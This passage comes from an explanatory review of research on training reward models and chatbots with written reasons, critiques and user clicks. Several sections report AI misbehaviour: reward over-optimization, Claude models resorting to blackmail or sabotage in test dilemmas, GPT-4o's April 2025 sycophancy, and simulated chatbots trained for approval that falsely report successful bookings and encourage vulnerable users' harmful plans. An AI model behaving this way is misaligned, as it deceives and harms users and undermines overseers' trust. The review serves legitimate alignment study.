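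On the creative writing pairs, which were outside the training data, training with graded reasons raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, while verdict-only training lowered it to 0.17, so most of the benefit came from preventing a decline. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

The controlled comparison makes this much stronger evidence for adding reasons than the 2024 result was against it. Models, like people, can still list the right reasons without having used them, but this model writes its reasons before the verdict, so they can at least influence it. The study also does not show that the reasons had to come from people, since it didn't test checklists that a language model had written from scratch.

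### Reference reasons from a stronger model

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that relied mostly on machine-written reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for every pair. For datasets that contained only labels, it had to justify the label. For HelpSteer3, it merged the raters' reviews into one explanation.

The researchers wanted to explain why two generative reward models had very different effects even though they were almost equally accurate, choosing the better answer in 74.1% and 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs. A chatbot trained with the first kept improving. A chatbot trained with the second earned higher and higher rewards while its performance on other tests collapsed, a clear case of over-optimization. The first reward model gave wrong reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and the second for 59%.

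In the researchers' illustration, a user says a presentation went terribly. The better answer is sympathetic, and the worse one lectures the user about the amygdala. A reward model picks the sympathetic answer but gives that answer's bulleted list as the reason. A chatbot trained with this reward model could learn to add bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

Lai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and another language model judged that the explanation had identified the decisive reasons, and 0 otherwise. This is cruder than the Alibaba researchers' score, which gives partial credit, but the results were similar. For a model with 14 billion parameters, training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the rate of wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training on both verdicts and reasons raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut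 the rate of wrong reasons to 29.2%.

The effect carried over to chatbots trained with these reward models. One chatbot's average score on eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with the original 14-billion-parameter model as the judge, to 59.4 with the verdict-only reward model, and to 61.7 with the one that had also learned from reasons. Training the judge on verdicts alone therefore added only 0.3 points to the chatbot's score.

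In the study, the share of HelpSteer3 pairs that a reward model judged correctly and for the right reasons correlated at 0.95 with how well the resulting chatbot did. Verdict accuracy alone correlated at 0.37. The comparison covers only about seven reward models, several of them closely related, and their accuracies all lay between 73% and 77%. Accuracy might predict chatbot performance better over a wider range.

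Gemini wrote the reference reasons and also checked whether other models' reasons agreed with them. When the researchers tested Gemini itself on HelpSteer3, only 5.6% of its correct verdicts had wrong reasons, less than half the rate of any other model. The measure therefore probably favours resemblance to Gemini as well as good judgement. This problem affects the chatbot results less, because they come from separate tests and a different model did the checking during training.

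Lai and colleagues admit that a pair can have several valid explanations, and that their method could penalise a good one that differs from the reference. They consider this a minor problem because strong models from other companies mostly agreed with Gemini. However, these models may agree because they learned from similar data, so their agreement does not establish what the raters were thinking.

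### Robots that learn from stated reasons

Robotics experiments make it easier to test whether a reason helps a model distinguish a cause from a correlate, because researchers can control which features correlate. Hwang and colleagues, who described the toy box whose size and colour always went together, built a simulated version with two cubes. In each comparison, the preferred robot arm movement was the one that handled the larger cube. In training for the task of picking up a cube, the larger cube was always red. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked whether the reward model still gave a higher reward for handling the larger cube.

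The ReCouPLe method represents each movement and the stated reason as vectors, which are lists of numbers. It then splits the movement's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it. If **v** is the movement's vector and **u** is the reason's, the first part is (**v**·**u** / **u**·**u**) **u**, and the second is **v** minus the first part.

Suppose, in a simplified two-dimensional case, that "the cube is larger" has the vector (1, 0). A movement with the vector (3, 4) splits into (3, 0), which concerns size, and (0, 4), which holds everything else. Training makes the first part predict the choice. In the strict version of the method, training also pushes the second part to give both movements the same score. If colour ends up in the second part, it can't account for why one movement won.

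The researchers compared this with a simpler use of the same reasons, in which the model also had to score movements by how well they fitted the reason. The table shows how often each reward model favoured the right movement in the picking task after the colours changed.

| Training | Two tasks | Four tasks | Four tasks, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences for this task only | 54% | 54% | 17% |
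| Preferences from all tasks | 60% | 71% | 53% |
| All tasks, reasons as an extra task | 62% | 70% | 81% |
| All tasks, strict version of ReCouPLe | 82% | 77% | 96% |

When the models received the positions of objects directly, the reasons helped only if ReCouPLe used them to split the vectors. When the models worked from images, the extra task also helped a lot, though less than ReCouPLe. But in the four-task test without images, the strict version of ReCouPLe did worse than preferences alone at pulling a cube (86% against 91%). A looser version scored only 60% on picking.

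Doubling the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task only marginally improved the methods without ReCouPLe, as the theory of confounded pairs predicts, while the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 91% on picking in the two-task test. The strict version still scored 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, so a company might not need to ask for a reason with every vote. Hwang and colleagues suggest asking for one only when it is likely to reveal the most about the cause.

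The conditions were favourable because a program supplied the reasons, and in the main cube experiment every reason was the same true sentence, "the cube is larger". A designer who knew that size mattered could have given that information once, or shown the robot some large blue cubes. The experiment shows that training can make good use of a correct reason, but not that people would supply correct ones.

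In another robotics study, a person supplied the reasons, but they turned out to be unnecessary. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of paths that a simulated vehicle took around obstacles. The annotator picked the better path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A small neural network learned to predict both the choices and the ticked reasons, and its score became part of the reward for training the vehicle.

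The researchers also tried a regularization term, which does not use the reasons and penalises the network for giving very large scores or scores that jump from one moment to the next. They trained vehicles with each combination, and three people compared the resulting paths without knowing which combination had produced them. The table shows how often a vehicle reached its goal without a collision, and how often the three people preferred its path, with a lower and a higher weight on the learned reward.

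| Training signal | Success, lower weight | Preferred, lower weight | Success, higher weight | Preferred, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Choices and regularization | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| All three | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

The reasons clearly helped compared with choices alone, but regularization helped at least as much. Adding reasons to regularization made little difference to which paths people preferred. With the higher weight, it may have lowered the success rate, although it slightly increased the vehicle's distance from obstacles.

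With so few comparisons, the network trained on choices alone probably learned an erratic score. The regularization term smooths the score directly. Predicting the ticks could have a similar effect, because the network has to represent paths in a way that helps it predict both ticks and choices. If so, part of the benefit may have had little to do with what the ticks meant. Nayak and colleagues could have tested this by assigning each set of ticks to the wrong pair.

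### Reasons supplied by the developer

Developers can also explain to a model why they want it to behave in a certain way, without involving raters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic after finding that its Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset in which the AI gave users thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas worked as well as a dataset of dilemmas 28 times its size. Its effect depended heavily on a final step, without which the rate was 19%. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should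 act and why. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the added reasons may not explain the whole effect. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These experiments tested ways to teach values that a developer had already chosen, so they cannot show whether raters' reasons would help a developer find out what users want.

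### Who wrote the reasons and how training used them

The way training uses reasons seems to explain much of the variation in results. The best evidence is the cube experiment with two tasks, where the same sentence raised accuracy on picking by 2 points when used as an extra task and by 22 points when used in ReCouPLe. Results with the Nvidia raters' explanations also support this, since training a model to copy them did harm in 2024 but using them as a checklist helped in 2026. However, the 2026 researchers also had a larger dataset, better starting models and different tests, so the change of method may not explain the whole difference.

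Copying is not always harmful. The chatbots that Just and colleagues trained also learned to reproduce rationales, but they did not have to write one before answering a user, so a bad rationale could not make the answer worse. The 2024 reward model, by contrast, had to write an explanation before every verdict.

It is less clear whether the source of the reasons matters. Raters' reasons and Gemini's both improved on training with verdicts alone, but no experiment here compares the two on the same pairs. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model can identify the correct answer, and a strong language model can often find an error in code without the rater's explanation. Human reasons should matter more when a choice depends on taste or on circumstances the text does not mention, like the hospital's stock of drugs. The HelpSteer3 checklists are poorly suited to testing this because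 GPT-5 was instructed to leave out subjective remarks.

A direct test would train the same model on the same pairs three times, each with a different set of reasons: the raters' own, a language model's guesses, and the raters' reasons shuffled among the pairs. If the shuffled reasons helped as much as the others, the benefit would come from having an extra task, as may have happened with the simulated vehicle. If the guesses helped as much as the raters' own reasons, companies could save the raters' time. The test would need to include pairs where the raters knew something the language model could not, and to let the raters say so.

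## Training experiments that use critiques in place of scores

A critique, unlike a rationale, needs only one answer, so it can replace or supplement the score that reinforcement learning normally gives that answer. In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) use book recommendations to show what a score leaves out. One system offers finance books to a reader of fantasy and adventure, and another offers books the reader has already finished. Both may get the same low score, but the first needs to change genre and the second needs to find new titles. A sentence from the reader would identify each system's mistake.

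### One critique and four ways to train on it

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example short enough to trace through every method. A user asks Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the user replies "Don't include n."

The oldest method uses the critique to revise the answer. A language model reads the question, the answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer, `range(1, n)`. Researchers then train the original model to produce that answer from the question alone, because the next person to ask the question will not have written a critique.

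Self-distillation skips the rewriting. The model processes its own first answer again with the critique in view, and researchers record how likely each token now is. They then train the model to match these probabilities without the critique. In effect, each possible token gets its own value:

value = log( P(token, given question and critique) / P(token, given question) )

Suppose the critique cuts the probability of the "+" after n from 90% to 5%. The value of "+" is then ln(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9. If the probability of a closing bracket in the same place rises from 5% to 90%, its value is about +2.9. Training on scores alone cannot locate the mistake this way. If two of eight attempts pass and each pass earns 1 point, a common algorithm subtracts the average score of 0.25 from each attempt's score, so every token in a failed attempt gets the value 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, including the correct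 ones.

Researchers can also train the model to predict the critique, such as "Don't include n," from the question and its own answer. This may teach the model to represent the features of an answer that critics object to, although it doesn't show the model a corrected function.

Finally, researchers can train a reward model to judge answers as the critic does. The model learns to write critiques such as "this includes n, which the user did not want" and to lower the answer's score accordingly. Researchers then use these scores as rewards in standard reinforcement learning.

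The example also shows a risk that all four methods share. Many programmers would expect "all numbers from 1 to n" to include n. This user was entitled to want n left out, but a model that learned the critique as a general rule would also leave it out for the next user, who may want it included.

### Revised answers

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested revision on summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote critiques of 100 machine-written summaries themselves. A version of InstructGPT produced 20 revisions of each summary, software picked the revision closest in meaning to the critique, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the posters' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, each figure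 has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) compares votes, critiques and demonstrations from the same people. For each of 5,000 training posts, a hired annotator chose between two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each method's summaries to the annotators' own, which were a higher standard than the Reddit authors' summaries.

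| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on those summaries, unrevised | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions made from critiques | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The reward model in the last row had learned only from the annotators' choices between two summaries. Using it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model, without any critiques, beat every method that relied on training alone. Votes without reasons therefore did better than critiques in this experiment, although the model had to write 64 summaries for each one it delivered. Combining votes and critiques did best, which suggests that they supplied partly different information. The 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation, so the gap between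 it and the other figures is approximate.

The critiques also explain only part of the improvement in the revisions. When the researchers asked the model to improve a summary without showing it a critique, evaluators preferred the new version 59% of the time. This rose to 64% with a critique, and to 69% when a language model also picked the best of five revisions. Revisions fixed the annotator's main complaint 50% of the time when the model saw the critique and 31% when it didn't. Evaluators also seem to have preferred longer revisions. The longest of the five revisions beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, while the language model's pick did so only 56% of the time.

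The 2022 result did not replicate with the new annotators. A model trained on 100 of their critiques did worse than the model that wrote the first summaries. Scheurer and colleagues think the quality of the critiques may explain this, because the critiques they had written themselves often stated what a better summary should include, while the annotators' critiques were more varied.

### Critiques from a stronger model

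Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used critiques written by a language model rather than by people. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, attempted a task. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as Llama, criticised the attempt, and Llama tried again.

They then trained Llama in two ways. In one, it learned to give its second answer straight away, without the critique. The reward was the second answer's score minus the average score of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, the reward was 0.75 for a correct second answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The usual method subtracts the average score of the second answers instead, so the model learns nothing when they are all right. Good critiques make this common. If 95% of second answers are right, all the answers in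 a group of eight will be right about two-thirds of the time.

In the other version, Llama was trained on both attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning and also learned to predict the critique. The table shows how well it did on its first attempt after training, without a critique.

| Test | Scores only | Trained on second answers | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
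| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were large on puzzles, where the test closely resembled the training, and small on maths. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the improvement was less than one extra problem solved. Language models graded the writing, so some of the higher marks may reflect preferences they share with the critic.

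In another test, which bears more directly on votes and reasons, Song and colleagues kept the method that trains on second answers but replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether Llama's previous answer was correct. Full critiques led to better first answers on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Since the training method was the same, the content of the critiques must have made the difference. But the critic was a far stronger model that could explain how to solve the problem. A person who notices only that the third step looks wrong would add much less.

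Practice with critiques was usually not enough by itself. When the researchers rewarded both attempts without either of the new methods, Llama's second answers improved, but its first answers to Knights and Knaves were right 35% of the time, no better than after training on scores alone. The exception was Binary Matrix, where this simpler training raised first-try accuracy to 95%, compared with 12.5% after training on scores alone, and the new methods added less than three percentage points.

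Critiques may teach more than corrections. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using AI agents that served airline and retail customers or shopped in a simulated online store. Google's Gemma 4 31B reviewed every step an agent took and, for each wrong step, wrote a critique and the action the agent should have taken. The researchers then trained some copies of the agent to write only the critiques and others to write only the corrected actions.

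The copies trained on critiques completed more tasks in all eight combinations of model and environment, by 5.0 percentage points on average. The gain was 17.7 points in one combination and averaged 3.1 in the other seven. The consistency is still surprising, because these copies never practised the right action at the steps they had got wrong. Perhaps a correction fits only one situation, while a critique gives a rule that applies to many, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. Training on both critiques and corrected actions beat training on corrected actions alone by 8.4 points on average.

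### Program errors and self-distillation

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench without feedback from people or a stronger model. The feedback on a failed attempt was a successful attempt by the same model, if there was one, and otherwise the output from running the code, such as an error message. Self-distillation with this feedback reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for training on scores, and it matched the score-trained model's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

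The words in the feedback account for only part of the advantage. After 60 training steps, self-distillation reached 39.9% from program output alone, 42.6% from the model's own solutions alone, and 48.3% from both. Program output helped when added to the solutions, but on its own it did not beat training on scores. A pass-or-fail score is enough to identify those solutions, so some of the advantage came from making better use of the same scores, not from richer feedback.

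Program output often reports a failure without explaining it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) calls such feedback "diagnostic rather than instructional". One message in the study reports a division by zero on line 73, but not why the divisor was zero. Self-distillation did worse when the model made only one attempt per problem and so had no successful attempts to consult. But when the single-attempt model also recorded the cause of each failure and kept a collection of lessons, it outperformed the ordinary version with eight attempts.

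In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned the main result of self-distillation. They noticed that the original experiment trained and tested the model on the same problems. It had held back half of each problem's test cases, but a program that passes some of them usually passes the rest. They repeated the experiment with half of the problems kept for testing.

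| Model | Change on new problems, scores only | Change on new problems, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

The models trained by self-distillation still gained 17 to 18 points on held-back test cases for the problems they had practised, so the original finding was real, but it did not measure performance on new problems. The original comparison also stopped after about 80 steps. After about 160 steps, the score-only versions of both Qwen models overtook self-distillation even on the practised problems. Half of LiveCodeBench is only about 65 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is fewer than two problems. But the researchers ran each experiment four times, and score-only training did better on new problems for all three models.

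Adhinarta and colleagues found something similar in science. When trained on chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B answered 77.7% of new chemistry questions correctly after self-distillation and 68.9% after training on scores. But across biology, materials science, physics and tool use, self-distillation lowered accuracy by an average of 16.6 points, while training on scores raised it by 1.6.

One possible explanation is that self-distillation discourages expressions of uncertainty. In a chemistry example from Hübotter and colleagues, the score-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong, while the self-distilled model used 764 tokens and got it right. They see this as more efficient reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) agrees that suppressing expressions of uncertainty can help in domains such as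 chemistry, but finds that it harms reasoning in others. A model that is given the solution has no need to express uncertainty. If it learns to write as confidently without the solution, it may stop catching its own mistakes.

Training on feedback does not always improve how a model performs without it. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports that search agents often did better with feedback in view, but that training did not reliably preserve this improvement when the feedback was removed. The agents drifted towards stock phrases and searches that had little to do with the question.

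These failures are evidence against a training method more than against critiques. The science experiments used only the model's own correct answers, with no written feedback. Song and colleagues also call one of their methods self-distillation, but it trains on complete second answers and checks each one against a score, so the re-test doesn't apply directly to it.

### A judge that learns from an expert's critiques

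Training a reward model on critiques lets a small number of critiques guide much more training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks without checkable answers. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on a suggested topic. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Stronger Claude models stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed critique of each story or plan and then scoring it out of 100.

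The main method has four steps:

1. The expert criticises and scores outputs from the model before it has had any training on the task.
2. A copy of that model learns to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. This copy becomes the judge.
3. The model trains by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert criticises a fresh batch of outputs, the judge learns from them, and training continues from step 3.

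The judge needs fresh critiques because training changes the model's stories. A judge that has learned only from early stories may misjudge later ones, which makes over-optimization more likely.

To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 outputs. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and they treated these gains as the maximum. The "performance gap recovered" is the share of the maximum gain that another method achieves. A method that raised the scores for stories by 31 points would recover about 80% of the gap.

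| Judge | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric written from expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on critiques, smaller datasets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Trained on critiques, largest dataset | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

A rubric is a set of written marking instructions. A language model wrote these rubrics after comparing the expert's critiques with the judge's. For plans, the judge did just as well without them. Haiku was probably good enough at judging plans that general instructions added little, but training on thousands of critiques still helped.

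Ye and Benton also trained a judge for stories on the expert's scores alone. It started with 20,000 judgements and received 10,000 more at each update, the same amount as the judge with the largest dataset. Over-optimization set in within 200 steps of every update. The judge trained on critiques was much more robust, although it went 800 steps between updates.

In another version, the judge learned from the expert's critiques but not the scores. It first graded stories with access to the critiques, then learned to give the same assessments without them. With the smallest dataset, it closed about 80% of the gap, as much as a judge trained on both critiques and scores. The scores apparently added nothing to the critiques, perhaps because a critique's tone already shows roughly what the score will be.

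This is some of the best evidence that written reasons protect against over-optimization, but the judges also differed in another way. The score-only judge had to produce a number immediately, while the others wrote an assessment first. Writing an assessment may help by itself, as it seemed to in Nvidia's 2025 reward models. A fairer control would be a judge that writes its own assessments and is rewarded when its final number matches the expert's. If that judge withstood optimization for as long as the judge trained on critiques, the benefit would come from reasoning before grading, and the expert would only need to give scores.

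Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data sometimes differed considerably. They tested the score-only judge only on stories. It failed after every update, so bad luck at a single point in training is an unlikely explanation, but the updates all came from the same few runs.

The expert was also easier to learn from than people would be. Its scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, but it had a single set of preferences, partly spelled out in its instructions (against clichés and explicit philosophical musing, for example). The human raters in Nvidia's data often disagreed about length and format. A language model's long, orderly critiques may also be easier for another language model to use than a tired editor's notes. The same expert judged the final stories, so the results show that the models learned to match its preferences but don't show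 whether human readers would enjoy the stories more.

Training directly on the expert's scores set the maximum against which Ye and Benton measured everything else, so an expert who could score every output would not need to write critiques. Critiques help by reducing the number of outputs the expert has to judge. Whether this saves time overall depends on how long a critique takes. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes to read and score a plan and another 10 to criticise it. Each explained judgement then takes three times as long as a score, but plans need only a tenth as many judgements, so the total time falls by 70%. For stories, full performance required a third as many judgements, so at the same rates critiques would save no time.

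### Critiques that mislead or go unused

A wrong critique can do more damage than a wrong score because a model can follow the critique in detail. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that self-distillation makes a model track its teacher token by token, so a flawed critique of a maths solution can reinforce the wrong steps. Tayal and colleagues similarly warn that models that see critiques while learning may come to follow them whether or not they are correct.

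A score can limit the damage from a bad critique. In Song and colleagues' method, if a bad critique leads to a wrong second answer, the model receives a negative reward and learns to avoid that answer. This works for puzzles with known solutions, but a short story is scored by a judge who may share the critic's mistake.

Even a correct critique doesn't help if the model can't act on it. In their first experiments, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the next largest less than 9%. Newer small models follow instructions far better, but *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* reports that the performance of self-distillation fell to near zero on base models, which have not yet learned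 to follow instructions.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave stronger models nearly ideal critiques to test how much they would improve. Leading models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got up to ten tries at each problem. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared it with the correct answer, and with the full solution if there was one, then explained the mistake without giving the answer away. All the models stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that the researchers thought the critiques made possible. On AIME problems, even the best remained 15 to 25 percentage points short. Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that stayed unsolved and found that most of the failures occurred because the model did not apply a clear and accurate critique.

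The same experiment provides good evidence that critiques are more useful than bare verdicts. With up to ten tries, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when it received critiques and 46.6% when it was told only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight problems out of 30. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two choices, even though a model that knows only that an answer is wrong could in theory succeed by trying every option.

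### The cost of writing critiques

Critiques are expensive to collect from people. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their 2023 dataset and its human evaluations, or up to $8 for each of the 5,000 training posts. This also paid for a vote and an ideal summary per post, so the critique alone cost less. Specialists would charge far more. Even the smallest dataset in Ye and Benton's story task started with 3,000 critiques, which would take a person 750 hours to write at 15 minutes each. Collecting far fewer is risky, because training on a small number of critiques at first reduced the judge's agreement with the expert.

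One response is to have models write critiques that help human raters find faults. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with summaries in 2022. *LaFFi* (2024) notes that they also included critiques in the training data, but needed large models and a lot of human data. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Tayal and colleagues cite it as one of several specialised critics that outperform the common practice of using one model to both write and criticise answers.

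A later method, described in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), rewards a critic when its critique helps another model improve its answer, so nobody has to decide which of two critiques is better. It produced better critiques and revisions than earlier methods on five tasks, including summarisation and coding. A critic trained this way should learn to be specific, because a vague complaint doesn't show the other model what to change.

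Some critiques are not worth collecting because the model would have fixed the fault anyway. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured this on 1,000 natural examples. A large model fixed the problem the user had raised in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and in 89% with it. A small model did so in 26% of cases without the feedback and 53% with it. As models improve, people's time may be best spent pointing out faults that models overlook.

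Model-written critiques are inexpensive, but their quality depends on the information the critic has. In Zeng and colleagues' main experiments, Gemma had access to the reference actions and the criteria for success, which the agents did not. When the researchers took this information away, the trained agents' success rate on customer service fell by 7.5 points on average. For two of the three agents tested, critiques written without this information led to worse results than plain corrections written with it. A developer can give a critic an airline's written rules, but nobody had written down that the user who asked for the numbers from 1 to n did not want n included, so only that user could supply the critique.

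## Thumbs-up data and user replies in deployed chatbots

Chatbot users often object to an answer by typing the objection into the chat. Far fewer click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The clicks are easier to train on than typed objections, and in April 2025 OpenAI added them to the reward signals used to train ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and many soon complained that it flattered them. ChatGPT told one user "you just said something deep as hell without flinching", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI changed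 the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, then spent about a day restoring the previous version, starting on Monday 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

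Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but their effects can add up. Suppose the primary reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.4 points. A thumbs reward that cuts this lead by 0.25 would alone leave the honest answer ahead, as would another change that cuts it by 0.2. Together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

The numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish real ones. It called its explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part", and thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI did not report, in either account, a test that removed only the thumbs reward. Thumbs data is therefore a plausible contributor, but the case does not prove that it would have produced the flattery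 alone.

It is also unclear how new the practice was. The first account describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of training, while the second calls the reward "additional". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time after collecting them for years. Perhaps the company had used them less directly before.

The reasons for the launch are better documented. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later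 called "the wrong call".

The A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in these tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. The testers' impressions did not depend on the clicks, but their description of the model as "slightly off" gave the company little to investigate.

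OpenAI then changed its review process. It promised to treat problems with deception or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early phase in which users would give direct feedback. A document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) describes the rollback and a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy. Such a reward can counter flattery because people have identified the problem, but training on approval may next produce a side effect that nobody has thought to measure.

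The use of thumbs data may also have been part of a wider commercial push. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase engagement. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show why agreeableness matters, but they don't isolate the effect of thumbs data from that of other decisions.

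### Experiments on training for approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot could learn from user approval. The researchers trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other language models. The training method learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it needs no preference pairs. After each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model again.

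Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political views. In another task, it tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

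The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a change would barely affect an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too. Mixing safety examples into training helped little, and using a language model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

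Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the descriptions of the vulnerable users included hints of gullibility. The experiments therefore show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's researchers used real feedback from a chatbot whose users could send a "Love" reaction. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on the Love reward. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

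| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

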